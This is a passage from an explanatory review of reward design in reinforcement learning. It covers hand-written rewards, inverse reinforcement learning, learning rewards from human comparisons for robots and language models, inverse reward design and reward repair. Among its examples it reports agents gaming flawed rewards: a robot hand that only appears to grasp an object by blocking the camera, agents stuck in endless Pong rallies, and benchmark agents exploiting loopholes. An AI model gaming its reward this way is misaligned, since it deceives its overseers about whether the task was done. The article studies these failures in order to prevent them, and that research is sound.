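| Parked or crash | Parked | Crash (3 to 0) | No |

The score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. With a crash penalty of 4, the crash and the parked car tie at 0, and the score rises to 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. With a penalty of 10, it reaches 1.

A reward function can score perfectly on guaranteed outcomes and still rank risky policies badly. In the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, with returns of 10, 0 and −50, the reward ranks all three outcomes correctly. But it also ranks a policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked, and a human stakeholder would probably disagree. If so, adding that policy to the comparison gives six pairs, of which the reward ranks five correctly, and the score falls to 0.67. The designer can find this fault only by including risky policies in the comparison.

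Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situations, because it shifts both returns by the same amount. EPIC, a measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, also ignores this kind of shaping. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, so a designer needs a reference reward that is already correct, whereas the coefficient needs only a person's preferences. EPIC is therefore useful for checking a modified version of a trusted reward, but not for writing the first one.

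Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in 2025 by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and made choices both with and without the coefficient. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the disagreements. The paper's headline figure of 41% is a relative increase in this success rate. Participants also rated the workload about 1.5 times lower with the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it.

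The test favoured the score, because the task metric determined both the "expert" ranking and which agents were judged better. Participants with the score therefore had a summary of almost exactly the information they needed. The study shows that practitioners struggle to extract this information from a reward function and videos; one wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The study leaves open how well the score works when a real expert's preferences are incomplete or inconsistent.

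A follow-up in January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues), came closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time one of the researchers had chosen between pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All of them could see the return their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change.

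The researchers then trained agents on everyone's final weights. Agents trained on weights from the participants with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other group, and the participants with the score reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042). In the group without the score, the standard error was 20 percentage points, as large as the average itself. With five people, that can happen only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

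The two studies support the same conclusion. The 2026 result is striking because the control group saw the same returns and lacked only the single number. But 22 participants, a grid and a simulated lander are weak evidence for a claim about reward design in general.

### Why few designers follow the advice

The obvious objection is that designers have ignored good advice for decades. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers in the review by Knox and colleagues used shaping, and the reviewers examined eight of those in detail. They report that none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. None used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe, although the theorem of Ng and colleagues was about twenty years old by then.

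Similarly, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that roboticists had mostly used ordinary shaping, while most studies of potential-based shaping had used grids and other simple systems. Roboticists who ignored the theorem therefore had little evidence that it would help on a robot.

Defenders of hand design can fairly reply that neglect of a method is not evidence that it fails, especially when courses and textbooks barely teach it. But professional researchers wrote the driving papers, and if they don't separate shaping from the task unprompted, a busy engineer probably won't either. Better hand design therefore needs something that makes people separate the two.

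Mandatory documentation is one possible way to improve hand design. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the policy paper by one of its authors, recommends a "reward report" for any real-world system. A report that had to justify each term of the reward function would at least expose shaping that nobody had thought about.

Better tools are another way to improve hand design. The coefficient is the most promising so far, but it doesn't remove much of the labour. In the Lunar Lander study, people with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for people without it. Muslimani and colleagues took this as a reason to stop asking people to set the weights and instead have an algorithm learn the reward directly from the comparisons.

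## The case for learning the reward from people

Advocates of learned rewards doubt that people should be writing numbers at all, even if better tools make it easier to set weights by hand. Most adults can drive, but few could say how many metres of progress make up for one abrupt lane change. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they drove competently but could not confidently write a reward function for "driving well". They could list what a driver cares about but not give the exact weights. From their own work on robots and conversations with engineers, they concluded that this difficulty was keeping reinforcement learning out of many practical uses.

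The reward function is not always trivial to write, even for tasks that sound much simpler than driving. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has to put a peg in a hole using camera images.

Instead of writing a reward function by hand, people can demonstrate a task, as driving instructors do, or judge somebody else's attempts. Judging takes the least skill, since a person who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues sought a method for such tasks that worked with feedback from non-experts. Such data can come from many people, so the reward need not depend on one programmer's opinion, although somebody still decides whom to ask and what to ask.

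### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes given behaviour, usually an expert's, optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the problem into the field from control theory.

A system that has learned an expert driver's reward can work out what to do in traffic the driver never met. This matters because motorway traffic is different on every trip, and a system that only copied the driver's actions would soon hit another car.

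Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of three squares. At each step it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring square, and it receives the reward of the square it is in. The discount factor is 0.9. An expert always walks to the right-hand square and stays there.

Ng and Russell proved exactly which rewards fit. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, the condition is

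(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ⪰ 0

R lists the reward for each situation, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ contains the chances of moving between situations when the agent takes the expert's action, and Pₐ contains those for some other action. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each situation, the return the expert would collect from there. So in every situation, the expert's action must lead to situations worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

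The reward [0.5, 0, 1] for the left, middle and right squares fits the expert, even though the left square has a higher reward than the middle one. Staying on the right for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The middle square is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the left square 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so each move to the right reaches a more valuable square. Any reward up to 0.9 for the left square, including any negative number, would also fit.

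All four rewards in this table fit what the expert did. They differ once somebody builds a wall between the middle square and the right-hand one:

| Reward (left, middle, right) | Best policy from the left square after the wall goes up |
|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | No preference |
| [0, 0.5, 1] | Move to the middle and stay |
| [0.5, 0, 1] | Stay on the left |
| [0, 0, 0] | No preference |

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any expert's behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding sensible preferences that didn't come from the expert's demonstrations. As The Gradient explains, they limited the size of the reward and chose the one that made the expert's action beat the next best action by the widest margin. They also favoured rewards that were zero in most situations.

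*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replies that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because any candidate with the same best policies as the true reward will do. In the corridor, that holds for the three non-zero rewards until the wall goes up. The ambiguity is therefore most harmful when the system has to act somewhere new, which was the reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour.

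Demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for experts whose choices are partly random. Watching the expert in the corridor after the wall went up would distinguish [0, 0.5, 1] from [0.5, 0, 1].

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

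Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. A policy's expected return is then

expected return = w · μ(π)

where w is the list of weights and μ(π) lists how much of each term the policy π accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. If the learner spends the same time in each lane as the expert and has the same number of collisions, it must earn the same return, whatever the weights are. The algorithm only has to match the totals:

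1. Estimate the expert's totals from the demonstrations.
2. Start with any policy and work out its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is tiny.
5. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights, work out its totals and go back to step 3.

At the end, a person picks one of the policies, or the algorithm mixes them. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds.

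They tested it on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. In the careful style, the driver and the learned policy each spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. The driver hit nobody, and the learned policy was in collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%.

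The weights also distinguished two drivers who were each in collision 6% of the time. The first kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, while the second stayed on the right-hand verge and came back onto the road to hit them. Abbeel and Ng reported six weights for each style, and the collision weight was the smallest of the six for the first driver and the largest for the second. But their theory guarantees nothing about individual weights, and there was no true reward to check against, so the main evidence is that the driving looked right.

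A person still chose the terms of the reward, and the method assumes a competent expert. Later work relaxed that assumption. The maximum-entropy method, described in the 2019 paper *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, matches the expert's totals for those terms without otherwise constraining behaviour, and it can use demonstrations from people who only roughly follow the best policy.

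### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts came closer. Christiano and colleagues built their method on such judgements. Three processes run side by side:

- The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the current reward model.
- The system takes pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
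- Another algorithm adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modelling a judge who perceives each reward with random error and picks whichever seems higher. The formula is exact if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

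Training reduces the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum is over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are swapped, and if they called it a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, P(1 ≻ 2), is 0.73. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers the total for clip 1 and raises the total for clip 2. With a step size of 0.5, each total moves by 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37, to about 0.83 and 0.57, and the predicted probability for clip 1 falls to 57%. If the person had chosen clip 1, as predicted, each total would have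 moved by only 0.13. In a real reward model the totals come from a network, so each update also changes the predictions for similar clips.

People sometimes press the wrong button, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and stops the model from predicting any answer with more than 95% confidence, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward.

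Preferences also leave some ambiguity about the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But if the agent can end a run early, the extra 5 might lead it to prolong the run. Christiano and colleagues made all runs the same length for a different reason. If a run ends when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad.

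### The 2017 experiments

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
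| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often short of the true reward |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Simulated cheetah running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned; changes of background confused the agent |

For comparison, a computer also answered the questions according to the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the computer's to equally efficient. Agents trained on 1,400 of the computer's answers did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

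Human judgments sometimes shaped the reward usefully without anyone writing a formula. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgments outperformed one trained on the score with a standard algorithm. But in Qbert, the agent trained on human judgments never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

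The results from human feedback are weaker evidence than they may appear in the table. Each comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages over three or five runs. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves on two of the robotics tasks and on all three new behaviours.

The backflip is the best-known result because somebody also wrote a reward for it by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formula, which in words is

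backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

Writing the formula took two hours, while the learned reward took less than an hour of comparisons. The robot trained on the formula did flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". That was the researchers' own opinion of two videos, and they had a method to promote. The formula contains no term for landing upright, and a designer could have added one. The experiment compares less than an hour of judging with a single two-hour attempt at a formula, so it does not show that no formula would have worked.

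### From simulated robots to language models

The method transferred to language models with few changes. The situation is the user's prompt, the action is the model's reply, and people compare two replies to the same prompt. In the standard sequence, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good replies, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives to the model's replies. Their example is a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about late work. A polite reply with an explanation should score higher than "Just say you were busy", but few programmers would try to write a formula for the difference. By 2022, developers were using this approach to turn language models into chat systems.

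By 2026, rule-based rewards, which a program computes by checking the output, had replaced learned rewards for some of these tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls rule-based rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and says human preferences are used to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Some developers who use human preferences skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

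Developers also have a middle option for open-ended work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language model scores a reply against a list of explicit criteria. Developers must still decide how much each criterion counts, and human comparisons can help with this. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers collected people's choices between plans for repairing harm that a computer-using agent had caused, then trained a reward model on those choices to pick the best plan. The model learned the weighting from the choices, so nobody had to set it by hand.

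### The costs, and what advocates reply

In 2017, human labelers took five hours to make about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game. Their work would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the cost of labels further would soon matter little. That claim is reasonable for an arcade game that anyone can judge in five seconds, but much less so for a long legal argument that a lawyer has to read.

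One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose more informative comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but this performed worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Another way is to use more than one kind of feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* points out that different sources of data may each remove some of the ambiguity that the others leave.

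*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called LEOPARD. It treats a good demonstration as something people prefer to whatever the agent currently does, and a bad one as something they like less. It converts every kind of feedback into rankings and uses the same formula for all of them. If a good demonstration has a predicted total reward of 2 and two of the agent's runs have 1 and 0, the chance that a person would pick the demonstration is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 67%. With only two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

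When feedback was scarce, LEOPARD did significantly better than the usual practice of learning from demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, and combining different kinds of feedback often helped. However, none of the feedback came from people. A program generated the preferences using the formula LEOPARD assumes, and agents trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations. Real people are unlikely to fit the formula as closely, so the results may not hold for human feedback.

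A reward model can also be badly wrong about situations its training data doesn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Their remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, which means labelling must continue throughout training. This may not be enough when a system searches hard for flaws in the reward model.

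More labels don't help with things that people can't see. The robotics tasks normally penalise heavy use of the motors, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't judge motor force from a video. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

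The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a single score, so it can fail to represent the combined preferences of many people. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The model fits the data best by scoring all three replies equally, which predicts an even split for every pair. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that drop the scores, learn directly which of two replies people prefer, and look for a policy that no other policy can beat on average.

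The main objection from defenders of hand design is that nobody can read a neural network's reward. *What Broke & Why* counts readability in favour of rule-based rewards, since a developer who knows the computation can reason about what behaviour it encourages. People who want a readable reward can fix the list of terms and learn only their weights, as Abbeel and Ng did. Christiano and colleagues gave up the list and judged the reward by the behaviour it produced. They argued that a simple hand-written formula often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

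## The case for treating a hand-written reward as evidence

Learning a reward from scratch discards whatever the designer already knew how to write down. A third group of researchers keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of the task. They consider it good evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares this to how people interpret speech. When somebody says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that the rest are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design draws similar conclusions from the designer's choice of reward.

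### From the written reward to the intended one

In their main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer considers only ground with grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works there. The robot then goes somewhere with lava, which the designer never thought about.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standard, in the training environment. It assumes nothing about how the reward works anywhere else. As a formula:

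P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · μ(w̃))

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, and w* is the list that expresses what the designer really wants. μ(w̃) lists how much of each reward term a robot using w̃ accumulates on average in the training environment, so w* · μ(w̃) is that robot's true return. β represents the designer's skill. The designer picks weights at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best ones when β is large.

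The robot has w̃ and needs w*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, turns the first formula round:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · μ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability of each candidate w* before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w* · μ(v)) over every reward v that the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z(w*), a candidate that gave high reward for all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

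### Why the lava weight stays uncertain

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps of dirt and one with four steps of grass. The designer assigns a reward of −1 for each step on dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for lava, which isn't on the map. The dirt route has a return of −6 and the grass route −8, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be 1, and suppose the only other reward the designer could have written makes the robot take the grass route.

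The table compares four candidates for the true reward, all equally likely at the start:

| True reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing the reward that leads to dirt | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −2, 0] | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33% |
| [−1, −2, −10] | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33% |
| [−1, −2, 5] | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33% |
| [−2, −1, 0] | −12 | −4 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

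The written reward almost rules out the last candidate, because a designer who preferred grass would hardly ever have sent the robot over the dirt. But it doesn't help to choose among the first three. No training route crosses lava, so the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero. The designer's 0 for lava is therefore no evidence about the true weight, which remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

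The same ambiguity caused trouble for inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards fit one expert's behaviour. Here it is useful, because it shows which parts of the written reward the robot shouldn't rely on.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the new map has a short cut with two steps of dirt and two of lava, and a way round with six steps of dirt. (The table leaves out the candidate that the evidence has almost eliminated.)

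| True reward | Short cut | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −2, 0] | −2 | −6 |
| [−1, −2, −10] | −22 | −6 |
| [−1, −2, 5] | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −5.3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −22 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the first row and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average return does the same. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, averaging over rewards is equivalent to planning with the average weights, which throws the uncertainty away. They instead choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

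ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

φ(ξ) lists the totals of each term along the trajectory ξ, and the minimum is over a sample of likely true rewards. By this rule the robot takes the way round.

The drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar ground that would be valuable. If the ground were gold worth 5 points a step, the robot would still go round it and give up 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

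Worst-case planning also depends on which reference point counts as zero. Suppose a programmer measures every return relative to the short cut. The short cut then scores 0 under all three candidates, while the way round scores −4, 16 and −14. Its worst case is −14, so the cautious robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the typical totals from training worked best. They suspect this is because their test maps resembled the training maps. The method is meant to protect against a programmer's oversight, but it still relies on a programmer to choose a suitable reference point.

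### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted how often the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- In the first, the robot could identify every terrain, including lava, but the designer's weight for lava was arbitrary.
- In the second, two sensors agreed during training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
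- In the third, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. A program fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares.
- In the fourth, a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, and the reward used its answer.

Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In the second version, the robots using inverse reward design headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. The third version gave much the same result as the first two, even though nothing in it marked lava as a separate terrain. This is the most impressive result of the four, because real designers can't label something they haven't thought of.

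The fourth version was much harder for every method. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, so the warning signs in the raw data were lost before the robot reasoned about the reward.

No person designed a reward in any of these experiments. The computer picked the weights at random in the first two versions, and the researchers fixed them in the other two. The experiments show that the inference works when its assumption about the designer holds, but they don't test whether human designers fit that assumption.

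### One reward for each environment

A written reward is evidence only about what was present when the designer wrote it, so rewards for several environments provide more evidence. Designers normally look for one set of weights that works everywhere, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine them with the same kind of inference:

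P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w*, Mₙ)

M₁ to Mₙ are the environments. A room with a vase but no people provides evidence about how far a robot arm should stay from vases, and a room with a person provides evidence about how far it should stay from people. The product combines this evidence without the designer having to weigh vases against people.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty set weights with sliders for five grid worlds, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, separate design took 51% less time on average, and participants rated it much easier. It also reduced regret, the true return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments. Separate design still did better when the researchers applied the same inference to the single shared reward,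 so the inference alone doesn't explain the advantage.

In further grid-world studies, separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. Its advantage disappeared with two terrains, because the shared reward was easy to find anyway, and with all five, because each separate reward was as hard to write as the shared one. Separate design was significantly faster with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it reduced regret overall.

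The participants also had an easier job than real designers because they didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. Ratner and colleagues showed them the desired trajectory and asked for weights that reproduced it. The studies therefore tested whether people can translate known behaviour into numbers.

### Choosing the next environment to test

Ratner and colleagues also found that harder environments, where few rewards produce the right behaviour, led to lower regret. When only a few rewards work, the designer's answer rules out more candidates. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses this idea to choose environments for the designer, so that designers can find faults during development rather than after the robot is in use.

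Their system looks for the environment where the designer's next answer should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. In the lava example, three candidates remain equally likely, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. They all have the same weights for dirt and grass, so another map with only those terrains would not help distinguish them. On the map with the short cut, the way round scores higher under the candidate with −10 for lava, and the short cut scores higher under the other two. If the designer answers reliably, there is a one in three chance that one candidate remains and a two in three chance that two do. The expected uncertainty therefore falls by 0.92 bits, to 0.67.

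He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones. With a simulated designer, their system found better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. One environment it proposed was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

They also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Rewards designed with the system's help broke the fewest of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. In some of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules. In several of these it narrowly missed another vehicle, so a tester who searched only for broken rules would have overlooked them. Nobody knew the true reward, so the rule count is only a rough measure of how good the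 rewards were. The experts also all came from the researchers' institution.

The method needs a simulator that can produce the situations the robot will meet. It also has to plan a trajectory for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment. This was manageable for a simplified car, but He and Dragan say how to do it efficiently is still an open question when each plan requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

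### Repairing a reward with comparisons

All of these methods still rely on designers to choose weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare trajectories instead, and use the answers to correct the hand-written reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, first appeared in October 2025. It adds a correction g to the written reward:

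repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each transition (a situation, the action taken and the situation that follows). Any reward can take this form, so the method doesn't limit what the system can learn. The method's advantage is that the correction may be much simpler than the whole reward, since a bad policy may come from mistakes on only a few transitions.

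The method also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward, which at first is just the written one.
2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

If the trained policy has found a loophole, its runs will contain the transitions that the written reward overvalues. The comparisons therefore concentrate on those transitions. The objective for fitting the correction has three parts:

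L(g) = L_pref(written reward + g) + λ₁ × average over A of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × average over B of [g(τ₊)²]

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons, and g(τ) is the total correction over a run. A contains the pairs the written reward already ranks correctly, and the second term discourages correcting them. B contains the pairs it ranks wrongly, with τ₊ as the run people preferred. The third term discourages changes to τ₊, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the other run. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, which fade as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

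Lowering one score can work better than raising the other. Suppose an agent can choose one of three actions, and the reference policy always chooses C:

| Action | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 6 | 5 |

The agent starts with A, and people prefer C. If the correction lowers A's reward to 5, the agent moves to B, the best action, after a single comparison. If the correction raises C's reward to 11, the agent copies the reference policy and never tries B.

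### Results against learning from scratch

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from an existing set of reward-hacking benchmarks. A program answered all the comparisons, using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Task | Behaviour under the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
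| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars where traffic joins a motorway | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than rewards learned from scratch on every task except traffic, where they performed equally well. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. Its policies also outperformed the reference policies. These first results came from only three training runs per method, so the researchers later ran nine, mostly with fewer rounds. Repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than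 repair after the first round of comparisons.

The tomato task shows what the written reward contributes. After about 1,800 comparisons, the system that learned from scratch had learned that runs with more visits to tomatoes were better. But it rewarded every visit to a tomato, not just the first as the true reward does, so its agent stayed on one tomato.

Both the objective and the choice of comparisons matter. With the ordinary comparison loss, repair gave worse and less stable results on all four tasks. Another method also learned a correction but compared only runs from the agent's own policy. On the tomato task, its agent kept returning to the sprinkler and the few tomatoes on the way, so the comparisons contained no information about the rest of the grid.

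Even the smaller number of comparisons is still large. At five seconds each, one round of the pandemic task would take a person almost nine hours, and nobody can judge a whole pandemic policy in five seconds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting the answers from human experts would have cost too much. Performance on the tomato task fell when they made the simulated answers noisier, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

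### How much the designer has to get right

Inverse reward design assumes that designers make random mistakes and are more likely to choose better rewards. These assumptions fit some habits of trial-and-error design. A designer who cuts a crash penalty from −50 to −5 to help a car learn may see the same training behaviour with both values. The inference would then treat both penalties as equally likely, and worst-case planning would allow for the larger one.

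Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. If a designer misjudges the unit of a damage term and doesn't notice that the car drives recklessly in training, the recklessness will count as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such biased errors as future work. Their method also requires the true reward to be roughly a weighted sum of the available terms. If the robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no such sum will separate safe from dangerous ground.

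The inference also requires knowing which environments the designer had in mind. Published papers often leave out even more basic details, as Knox and colleagues found for self-driving cars.

Preference-Based Reward Repair needs a written reward that contains useful information, though it doesn't need a model of how the designer went wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on the tomato task with a random neural network in place of the written reward, and it never reached near-optimal performance. They conclude that learning from scratch is probably better in such cases.

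The written reward can still be far from correct. The penalties in the objective work best when the written reward overvalues bad behaviour, but repair also beat the alternatives on three tasks with rewards that undervalued good behaviour, though it needed more comparisons on the tomato task. In the insulin task, the written reward tracks the cost of insulin and hospital visits, which is a poor goal for a doctor but still carries some information about the patient's health.

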